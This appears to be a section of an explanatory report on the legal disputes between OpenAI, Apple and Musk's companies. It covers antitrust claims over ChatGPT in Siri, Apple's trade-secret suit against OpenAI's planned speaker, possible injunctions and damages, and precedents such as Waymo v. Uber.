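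Musk's companies alleged that Apple and OpenAI had conspired to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's X Corp, SpaceXAI resolve Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple* (2026). They sought billions of dollars in damages, Bloomberg Law reported. Musk's companies argued that the integration gave OpenAI exclusive access to billions of users' prompts, which it could use to train its models and stay ahead of competitors.

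The companies' privacy terms weaken that argument, because they bar OpenAI from training its models on requests from people who haven't connected an account. OpenAI also argued that xAI had not shown specific harm from the integration, and accused Musk of "a campaign of lawfare", according to PYMNTS, a business news site. In 2025, Judge Mark Pittman nevertheless refused to dismiss the case.

Musk's companies resolved their claims against Apple in September 2026. Neither side disclosed the terms, according to Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*. OpenAI, still a defendant, filed an emergency motion to see them. Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* reported its argument that the settlement might undermine the remaining claims. (xAI is now called SpaceXAI.)

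Judge Pittman ordered Apple and Musk's companies to give him a copy of their antitrust settlement to read in private, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI, Apple Must Show Texas Judge Antitrust Deal Terms*. The court then ruled that OpenAI could not see the settlement because it was irrelevant to the case against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

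Apple might have promised to include Grok in Siri as part of the settlement. OpenAI would have wanted to know that, because it would help show that the ChatGPT agreement does not shut out competitors. The court's ruling is weak evidence against such a promise, because the court may have decided that a deal made in 2026 had no bearing on what happened in 2024 and 2025.

As of early December, the court appears not to have decided the case against OpenAI or ruled on OpenAI's request for a decision without a trial. The case now threatens the integration less, because Apple, which controls Siri, is no longer a defendant. OpenAI could still have to pay damages, and might then question whether to keep a feature that has brought it so few users.

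### Competition law in the United States and Europe

American companies, even very large ones, can usually choose whom they do business with. A narrow exception comes from *Aspen Skiing*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a company that ran three of the four ski areas in Aspen. The company stopped offering a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, although the ticket had been profitable, and the court upheld a verdict against it. In 2004 the court described that decision as close to the outer limit of antitrust law.

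OpenAI could cite *Aspen Skiing* if Apple ended the integration, but its case would probably be weak. Apple could give ordinary business reasons, such as the arrival of Siri AI. It could also quote what OpenAI told the Texas court about the integration's poor results. Those statements would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that losing the integration had seriously harmed it.

Removing the ChatGPT app would be riskier for Apple because of a case the US Justice Department and a group of states brought in March 2024. They accuse Apple of illegally protecting a smartphone monopoly by holding back products that would make it easier to leave the iPhone, such as digital wallets and "super apps", which combine many services in one app. The case is not about chatbots, and it predates the announcement of Apple's partnership with OpenAI. But ChatGPT has started to resemble a super app, since it can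 now pay for things and carry out tasks in other services. The government's lawyers could cite its removal as another example.

In June 2025, the judge in that case refused to dismiss it, and the two sides moved on to gathering evidence. A final ruling was then likely to be years away, so for now the case gives Apple a reason to be careful but does not require it to do anything for OpenAI.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on the largest technology platforms. It can cover virtual assistants, but regulators had not designated any by September 2026, Constantin reported. Apple therefore has no DMA duties for Siri as an assistant.

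It does have duties for iOS and the App Store, which regulators designated in 2023. Apple must give app developers fair and non-discriminatory access to the store, and must let other companies' services work with the same iPhone features as its own. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 10% of its worldwide annual sales, which for Apple would be more than $40 billion. They have never fined Apple close to that much. In April 2025 they fined it €500 million over its restrictions on app developers.

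Under these rules, Apple would need a good reason to remove the ChatGPT app in Europe. It would not have to renew a contract with OpenAI, though it might have to give all chatbots similar access to the iPhone. Europeans can also install apps from stores other than Apple's, so OpenAI would have another way to reach them.

Apple's safest course is probably to let users choose among several chatbots. Musk's companies accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT, and OpenAI could accuse it of retaliation if it dropped ChatGPT altogether. Offering ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would help Apple answer both complaints.

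### A settlement that includes ChatGPT

The companies could settle the trade-secrets case and revise the ChatGPT agreement at the same time. Apple did something similar with Qualcomm, which makes modems that connect phones to mobile networks. Apple sued Qualcomm over its licence fees in January 2017 and stopped using its modems in new iPhones in 2018. In April 2019 the companies dropped their lawsuits against each other and announced a six-year licence and a new agreement for Qualcomm to supply chips.

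Apple needed Qualcomm's modems for its first 5G iPhones, but it doesn't need ChatGPT nearly as much. OpenAI may therefore have to offer something else, such as money, limits on its recruiting or an independent check of its device designs. In return it could ask for a more prominent place in Siri, or for Apple to leave its suppliers alone. The two sides could also agree to end the integration on a fixed date.

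No report suggests that the companies are discussing such a deal. OpenAI said in August that it had offered to work with Apple, and its plan to go public gives it a reason to end the uncertainty. Apple may prefer to wait until it has seen OpenAI's documents, because it can demand much more if they show that OpenAI used Apple's secrets in its speaker.

### Apple and Samsung

Apple has also fought a long court case against a company it relied on. In April 2011 it sued Samsung in the same federal district, accusing Samsung of copying the iPhone's design and features in its Galaxy phones. At the time, Samsung made the iPhone's main processor and supplied memory chips.

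A few days later Tim Cook, then Apple's chief operating officer, told analysts that Samsung was a valued supplier and that he expected the relationship to continue. His complaint was with Samsung's phone division. Apple has similarly kept the ChatGPT agreement out of its case against OpenAI.

Apple and Samsung kept doing business throughout their case. A jury awarded Apple about $1.05 billion in August 2012, but appeals and retrials over the amount continued until the companies settled in June 2018. Apple moved much of its processor production from Samsung to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, starting with the 2014 iPhones, but went back to Samsung for some of its 2015 processors. In 2017 it bought Samsung's screens for the iPhone X because few other companies could make enough of them.

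The Samsung case shows that Apple can sue a partner for years without cutting it off, especially when Apple needs what the partner supplies. Apple could not have sold iPhones without processors, and replacing Samsung's took years. But Apple already has its own replacement for most of what ChatGPT does in Siri, so it could end this partnership much more quickly.

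## Could the dispute delay or change OpenAI's first device?

The lawsuit could force OpenAI to change parts of its speaker or delay its release, but no known court order stops the company from finishing or selling it. The riskiest period is early 2027, when Apple will have OpenAI's engineering documents and could ask Judge Davila to ban something it finds in them. The speaker may already be on sale by the time a jury reaches a verdict.

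The speaker would be OpenAI's first major consumer device, but not its first hardware. On 15 July 2026, five days after Apple sued, OpenAI launched the Codex Micro, a $230 miniature keyboard for programmers. OpenAI made it with the design company Work Louder, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils first hardware device amid Apple trade secret lawsuit* (2026).

### Whether the schedule has already slipped

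*OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, published three days after Apple sued, that OpenAI had not changed its schedule for the device. That was too soon for the lawsuit to have had much effect. The Next Web covered a filing in which OpenAI blamed Apple for the dispute, and its article, *OpenAI tells the court Apple’s trade-secret case is “a mess”*, claimed that the suit was already "creating delays and complications". But the article cited only the site's own earlier reporting and did not say how long the delays were or what caused them.

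In his 6 December column, Gurman still expected the device in 2027. Both accounts could be right, because a launch that moved from February to October would still be in 2027. OpenAI will probably miss its target of unveiling the device in 2026, but companies often miss such targets for reasons other than lawsuits.

Patricia Dyck, a lawyer quoted by Biermann (2026) in *Apple’s trade secret attack on OpenAI to put onboarding hygiene*, initially expected OpenAI's hardware development to be "completely derailed". Nothing reported since July supports that. An analyst cited by Sohail (2026) in *Analyst Calls Apple’s And OpenAI’s Relationship “Increasingly Fragile”* said the suit could delay the hardware even if Apple proves nothing. That is plausible, because suppliers and job candidates may become cautious long before a verdict.

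### An order against a part or process

A broad injunction could restrict OpenAI's use of particular information, manufacturing processes, suppliers or work by former Apple employees. Lowenstein Sandler warned that OpenAI might then have to "pause, rework, or abandon" parts of its hardware programme.

How much a ruling against OpenAI would disrupt the device would depend on which part it covered. Suppose Davila found that the finish on the speaker's housing came from Apple's secret technique, and barred OpenAI from using it. OpenAI could keep the electronics and switch to a painted or plastic housing, so the speaker would look different but work the same. It would need to find a supplier, test whether the new finish wears well, and perhaps scrap housings it had already made.

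Customers wouldn't notice a ban on a method of testing circuit boards, though OpenAI might produce boards more slowly until it had another way to find the faulty ones. Replacing the battery could take longer, because a battery with a different shape might force engineers to move the parts around it, and a new lithium battery has to pass safety tests before a company can ship it.

No court is known to have barred any part or process, and Apple has not publicly identified a component of the speaker that contains its secrets. But OpenAI's October commitment not to use the disputed information could have the same effect as a ban. If OpenAI's engineers find that a part depends on that information, they have to replace it.

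Apple could also ask for a specific ban before trial. It would have to meet the test for a preliminary injunction, and federal rules would normally require it to put up money to compensate OpenAI if the ban turned out to be wrong. Apple can easily afford that, so the requirement would be only a mild deterrent.

### Redesign by a separate team

If OpenAI suspected that a part relied on Apple's information, it could give the work to engineers who had never seen that information. Companies call this a clean-room design. It usually works like this:

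1. Lawyers and technical experts work out which parts may be affected and who has seen the disputed information.
2. Someone writes down what the new part must do, such as "run for eight hours and fit in this space", without explaining how.
3. A reviewer checks that this description gives away nothing secret.
4. The new team designs the part from the description and public sources, and keeps dated records of its work.

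Phoenix Technologies used this method in the 1980s to avoid copying IBM's code when it wrote software that made other computers compatible with IBM's PC. Avoiding a trade secret can be harder, because even a hint that one approach doesn't work might count as Apple's "negative know-how".

OpenAI may be able to find a separate team even though it hired many of its hardware engineers from Apple. Apple says it lets employees see a project's files only if they work on that project, so a former Apple camera engineer may know nothing about Apple's unreleased batteries.

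OpenAI may not need a redesign if it can prove that it developed the speaker independently. It confirmed in November 2025 that it had completed its first prototypes, about three months before Liu allegedly found that he could still open Apple's files. Nothing in those prototypes could have come from the files he downloaded afterwards. But the timing doesn't help OpenAI with Apple's allegations about Tan or metal finishing, or with later changes to prepare the speaker for mass production, when the circuit-board presentation would have been most useful.

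Dyck thought OpenAI would be best off redesigning the device from scratch. That seems excessive on the public evidence, since replacing a few parts would cost far less. There are no reports that OpenAI has begun either redesign.

### Suppliers who hesitate

Even without a court order, a supplier could turn OpenAI away because it fears losing Apple's business, or having to hand over documents and send its engineers to testify. OpenAI would then have to find another company, wait for it to make moulds or set up machines, and test its first parts, which can hold up the whole device even if only one part is missing.

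There is some evidence that the dispute could delay or change the device, but it comes from OpenAI. In its countersuit, OpenAI alleges that Apple's threats led one supplier to move its production to a night shift and another to drop planned work. Apple denies trying to suppress competition. It is unclear from the reports whether either incident delayed the speaker.

The night-shift allegation also suggests that at least one supplier was already making something for OpenAI, perhaps parts for test units. If so, the project had moved beyond drawings and handmade prototypes. But the reports don't date the incident, so the supplier may have acted before Apple sued.

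### Engineers moved or put off joining

Davila could restrict what a particular engineer works on if there were evidence that the engineer threatened to misuse a secret. OpenAI could also do this voluntarily, for example by taking an accused engineer off circuit-board work until the case ends.

Apple has identified 14 people as defendants, possible witnesses or otherwise involved. If all of them worked on the device team, which had just over 200 people in February, they would make up about 7% of it. OpenAI could probably manage without most of them for a while, unless one was the only person who understood an important part. There are no reports that OpenAI has moved or dismissed any of them because of the lawsuit.

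The suit could also make hiring harder, as iClarified's *Apple Lawsuit Threatens to Derail OpenAI's Push for an iPhone Rival* (2026) warned. An Apple engineer considering a job at OpenAI now has good reason to expect Apple to examine their work laptop after they leave.

Neither company has published hiring figures that would show whether this is happening. In July, Apple counted more than 400 of its former employees at OpenAI. In November, OpenAI said that 400 had moved, according to The Straits Times. That might mean hiring had slowed, but OpenAI may have been repeating Apple's number.

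### The time of Tan and other leaders

Tan has to help defend himself against Apple and iyO while preparing the speaker for production. Federal rules normally limit a deposition to one seven-hour day, but a witness may spend several more days reviewing old messages with lawyers.

Under Davila's October timetable, Tan's deposition was likely to fall in late November or December, when OpenAI was supposed to unveil the device. There are no reports that the deposition has taken place or that Tan has stepped back from his work.

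The lawsuit could also set OpenAI's interests against Tan's. Dyck told Biermann that OpenAI's best defence was to blame its employees and say it knew nothing about any wrongdoing. OpenAI could try that with Liu, but it would be much harder with Tan, its chief hardware officer, because courts generally treat what a senior executive learns in the job as known to the company. Blaming Tan would also put OpenAI in conflict with the person responsible for getting the speaker built.

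### OpenAI's share offering

OpenAI is preparing to go public and is aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, Claims Journal reported. To do so in the United States, it must publish a prospectus that describes its business, its main risks and any important lawsuits. Investors can sue over a serious misstatement in the prospectus even if it was unintentional.

OpenAI will therefore have to be more careful than it was in August, when it said it had none of Apple's trade secrets. To repeat that in a prospectus, it would need to be confident that none of its former Apple employees had brought any with them. It would be safer to say that it believes Apple's claims have no merit.

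Because of the offering, OpenAI might delay the speaker, or settle and agree to change a part, to avoid having a judge halt sales soon after investors have bought shares. But investors also want to see new sources of income, which gives OpenAI a reason to launch sooner.

The speaker would be a small part of a company that size. Selling five million speakers at $300 each would bring in $1.5 billion, about 0.1% of the target valuation. Investors may care more about whether the case threatens OpenAI's later devices or shows that its managers ignored the law. OpenAI does not appear to have published a prospectus that discusses the lawsuit, and no report says it has changed the speaker's schedule because of the offering.

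### If the speaker goes on sale before the trial

OpenAI could start selling the speaker several months before the July trial, since The Information reported that deliveries would begin in February 2027 at the earliest. The trial could also be delayed. Biermann reported that the median trade-secret case takes more than three years to reach trial, while this one is scheduled to take about a year.

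| | Speaker not yet released | Speaker already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Apple relies on OpenAI's documents and prototypes | Apple can also buy a speaker and take it apart |
| Damages | Experts have to estimate future sales | Experts can use actual sales and profits |
| Secrecy | An order could keep Apple's information from getting out | A secret that anyone can learn from the speaker is no longer secret |
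| Effect of a ban | OpenAI postpones the launch or changes the design | OpenAI stops selling the speaker until it changes the design |

Apple could examine the metal finish by taking a speaker apart, but it probably could not tell how OpenAI had tested the circuit board.

An early launch would make a complete ban harder to justify, because judges consider the public interest and customers would already own the speaker. A judge would be especially reluctant to order OpenAI to switch off speakers in people's homes. But if OpenAI knowingly sold a product containing Apple's secrets after promising not to use them, a jury would be more likely to find that it acted wilfully.

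Apple may learn well before the July trial whether the speaker's design contains its information, because fact discovery closes on 12 March. If Apple finds that it does, it could ask Davila to block the launch before the trial. A launch in April or May would face that risk, while an autumn launch could be affected by an order issued after the verdict.

### What Apple could win after a trial

If the jury found for Apple, Davila would decide whether to grant a permanent injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange*, a 2006 patent case, the Supreme Court held that even a winning plaintiff must show irreparable harm to get an injunction, and must show that the injunction would be fair and would not harm the public interest. Many courts apply the same test to trade secrets.

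A permanent injunction could bar OpenAI from using a trade secret for as long as it stayed secret. Davila could instead limit the ban to the time OpenAI would have needed to develop the same thing lawfully.

The Ninth Circuit approved an order of this kind in *Lamb-Weston v. McCain Foods* (1991), a case about curly fries. McCain had developed its cutting blade with help from a contractor who had also worked on Lamb-Weston's. The trial judge barred McCain for eight months from making or selling fries cut with such a blade. Apple's metal-finishing allegation also involves an outside company that worked for both competitors.

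A head start can run out before a court acts. Suppose OpenAI obtained a testing method in February 2026 that would have taken it 18 months to develop. Its advantage would end in August 2027, only weeks after the trial began. OpenAI would argue there was nothing left to ban, while Apple would say OpenAI should still lose the 18 months it had gained.

In exceptional cases where a ban would be unfair, the DTSA also lets a judge allow a defendant to keep using a secret if it pays.

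#### Four ways to calculate the money

Apple has asked for each of these:

- **Actual loss:** the money Apple lost, such as profits on HomePods that people would have bought if OpenAI had not used its secrets.
- **Unjust enrichment:** what OpenAI gained, such as profits from the speaker or research costs it avoided. Apple can recover this as well as its own losses, but not twice for the same harm.
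- **Reasonable royalty:** a licence fee, which replaces the first two.
- **Exemplary damages:** up to twice the ordinary award on top, if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious.

OpenAI has made it easier for Apple to argue that it could lose sales to OpenAI's devices. In August, OpenAI told the court it was building something "entirely new and different from anything at Apple", MacRumors reported. In its countersuit, it said its devices threatened to "outcompete Apple on what Apple views as its own turf". The two statements are compatible, since a new kind of product can still take customers from an older one, but Apple's lawyers will probably quote the second.

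An award based on research costs could be much larger than one based on a royalty, but appeals courts disagree about when a plaintiff can recover those costs. In 2020 the Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, upheld $140 million for the medical-software company Epic Systems, based on research costs the defendant had avoided. In 2023 the Second Circuit, in New York, threw out a $285 million award in *Syntel v. TriZetto*, partly because the owner's secrets had kept their value. Neither decision binds Davila.

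#### An invented example

The sales and royalty figures here don't come from the case. Suppose OpenAI sells 5 million speakers at $300 each, and a jury sets a fair royalty at 2% of sales.

- Sales: 5 million × $300 = $1.5 billion
- Royalty: 2% of $1.5 billion = $30 million
- Largest possible exemplary damages: 2 × $30 million = $60 million
- Largest possible total: $90 million, before interest and lawyers' fees

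That total is less than 1.5% of the $6.5 billion OpenAI agreed to pay for io. If the jury instead found that OpenAI had avoided $200 million in research costs, OpenAI would have to pay at most $600 million.

A delay could cost more than the royalty. If OpenAI expected to sell the 5 million speakers evenly over a year, a six-month ban would delay sales of 2.5 million of them, worth $750 million. Some customers would wait, but others would buy a competitor's speaker. OpenAI would still have to pay its engineers and perhaps its suppliers during the ban.

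### Waymo and Uber

The closest precedent is *Waymo v. Uber*. Anthony Levandowski, a senior engineer on Google's self-driving car project, downloaded about 14,000 files shortly before leaving in January 2016. Uber bought his new company, Otto, that summer and put him in charge of its own self-driving programme. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, sued Uber in February 2017.

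In May 2017 Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to return the files and bar Levandowski from working on lidar, the laser sensors that help a car detect its surroundings. He let Uber's self-driving programme continue, and the cars Uber was testing on public roads used another company's lidar. Uber fired Levandowski later that month for not cooperating with its investigation.

Waymo and Uber settled in February 2018, after four days of trial. Waymo received Uber shares worth about $245 million, and Uber agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information in its cars. The agreement was still affecting Uber in 2019, when it told shareholders that an independent expert had found problems with some functions of its software and that it might have to redesign them or pay for a licence.

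Dyck told Biermann that Uber abandoned its programme and that OpenAI should consider a similar change of direction. Uber lost its leading engineer and a lot of money because of the lawsuit, but it continued the programme for almost three years after the settlement. The lawsuit was only one of its problems. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018, which halted testing for months, and the programme was expensive and losing money when Uber sold it in December 2020.

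Apple's case differs from Waymo's in important ways. Waymo could show that the head of Uber's programme had taken the files himself. Apple's best evidence of downloading concerns Liu, who does not run OpenAI's hardware division, and its evidence against Tan is mostly about interviews. Waymo's case also centred on lidar, whereas Apple claims secrets in almost every stage of making a device, so a judge could find it harder to write an order for Apple that is both effective and specific. Uber had no self-driving car to sell to the public, but OpenAI may have a speaker in the shops by July.

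Apple settled its trade-secrets case against Rivos, a chip startup that had hired more than 40 people from Apple, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Settle Trade Secret Lawsuit With SoC Startup Rivos* (2024). Claims Journal's *Apple is Settling Chip Secrets Theft Case Against Startup Rivos* (2024) reported that the settlement provided for experts to examine Rivos's systems so that Apple's confidential information could be removed. OpenAI could accept similar terms without cancelling the speaker, but the examination would take longer because OpenAI has about ten times as many former Apple employees.

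### xAI and OpenAI

OpenAI's best precedent is the case it defended against xAI, which accused it in September 2025 of hiring xAI employees to obtain secrets about xAI's Grok chatbot and data centres. xAI alleged that some of them had taken source code and other confidential material when they left.

Judge Rita Lin, who sits in the same federal district as Davila, dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to try again. In her view, hiring people who had taken files was not enough to make OpenAI liable. xAI also needed facts suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged them to take the files or that they had used the material at OpenAI. OpenAI has since sought to recover its legal costs from xAI, according to The Next Web.

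By the same reasoning, Apple can't win by pointing to 400 departures, and Liu's downloads do not by themselves make OpenAI responsible. If Apple proves nothing more, it will have little basis for an order against the speaker.

But Apple's allegations about Tan's interviews, the exit guide and the metal-finishing technique concern OpenAI's own conduct. Lin found that xAI's complaint lacked allegations of that kind. Lin's decision also does not bind Davila.

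### What the speaker would gain from the countersuit

If OpenAI won its claims about suppliers, Davila could order Apple to stop threatening them. OpenAI might then get daytime production, a wider choice of manufacturers and perhaps better prices. But he could not force a factory to work for OpenAI, and some factories might still put Apple first because it places much larger orders.

On the trade-secret claim, OpenAI could ask the court to bar Apple from using the files that the returning employee allegedly took. If Apple had used them to bring a home device to market sooner, a head-start injunction could delay that device and give OpenAI's speaker more time without a new competitor. OpenAI would have to prove that Apple used the files, and the only evidence of this it has published is the timing of Apple's products.

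Damages would help the speaker less. Without sales, OpenAI would struggle to show how much profit it had lost. It has also reportedly raised more than $180 billion, so it does not need an award from Apple to finish the speaker.

Any such order would probably come too late to help a launch in the first half of 2027. It would mainly benefit later production runs and devices that may follow, such as the lamp or the glasses. Winning the countersuit also wouldn't protect the speaker from Apple's claims. If the jury found for both companies, Davila could restrict the products of both.
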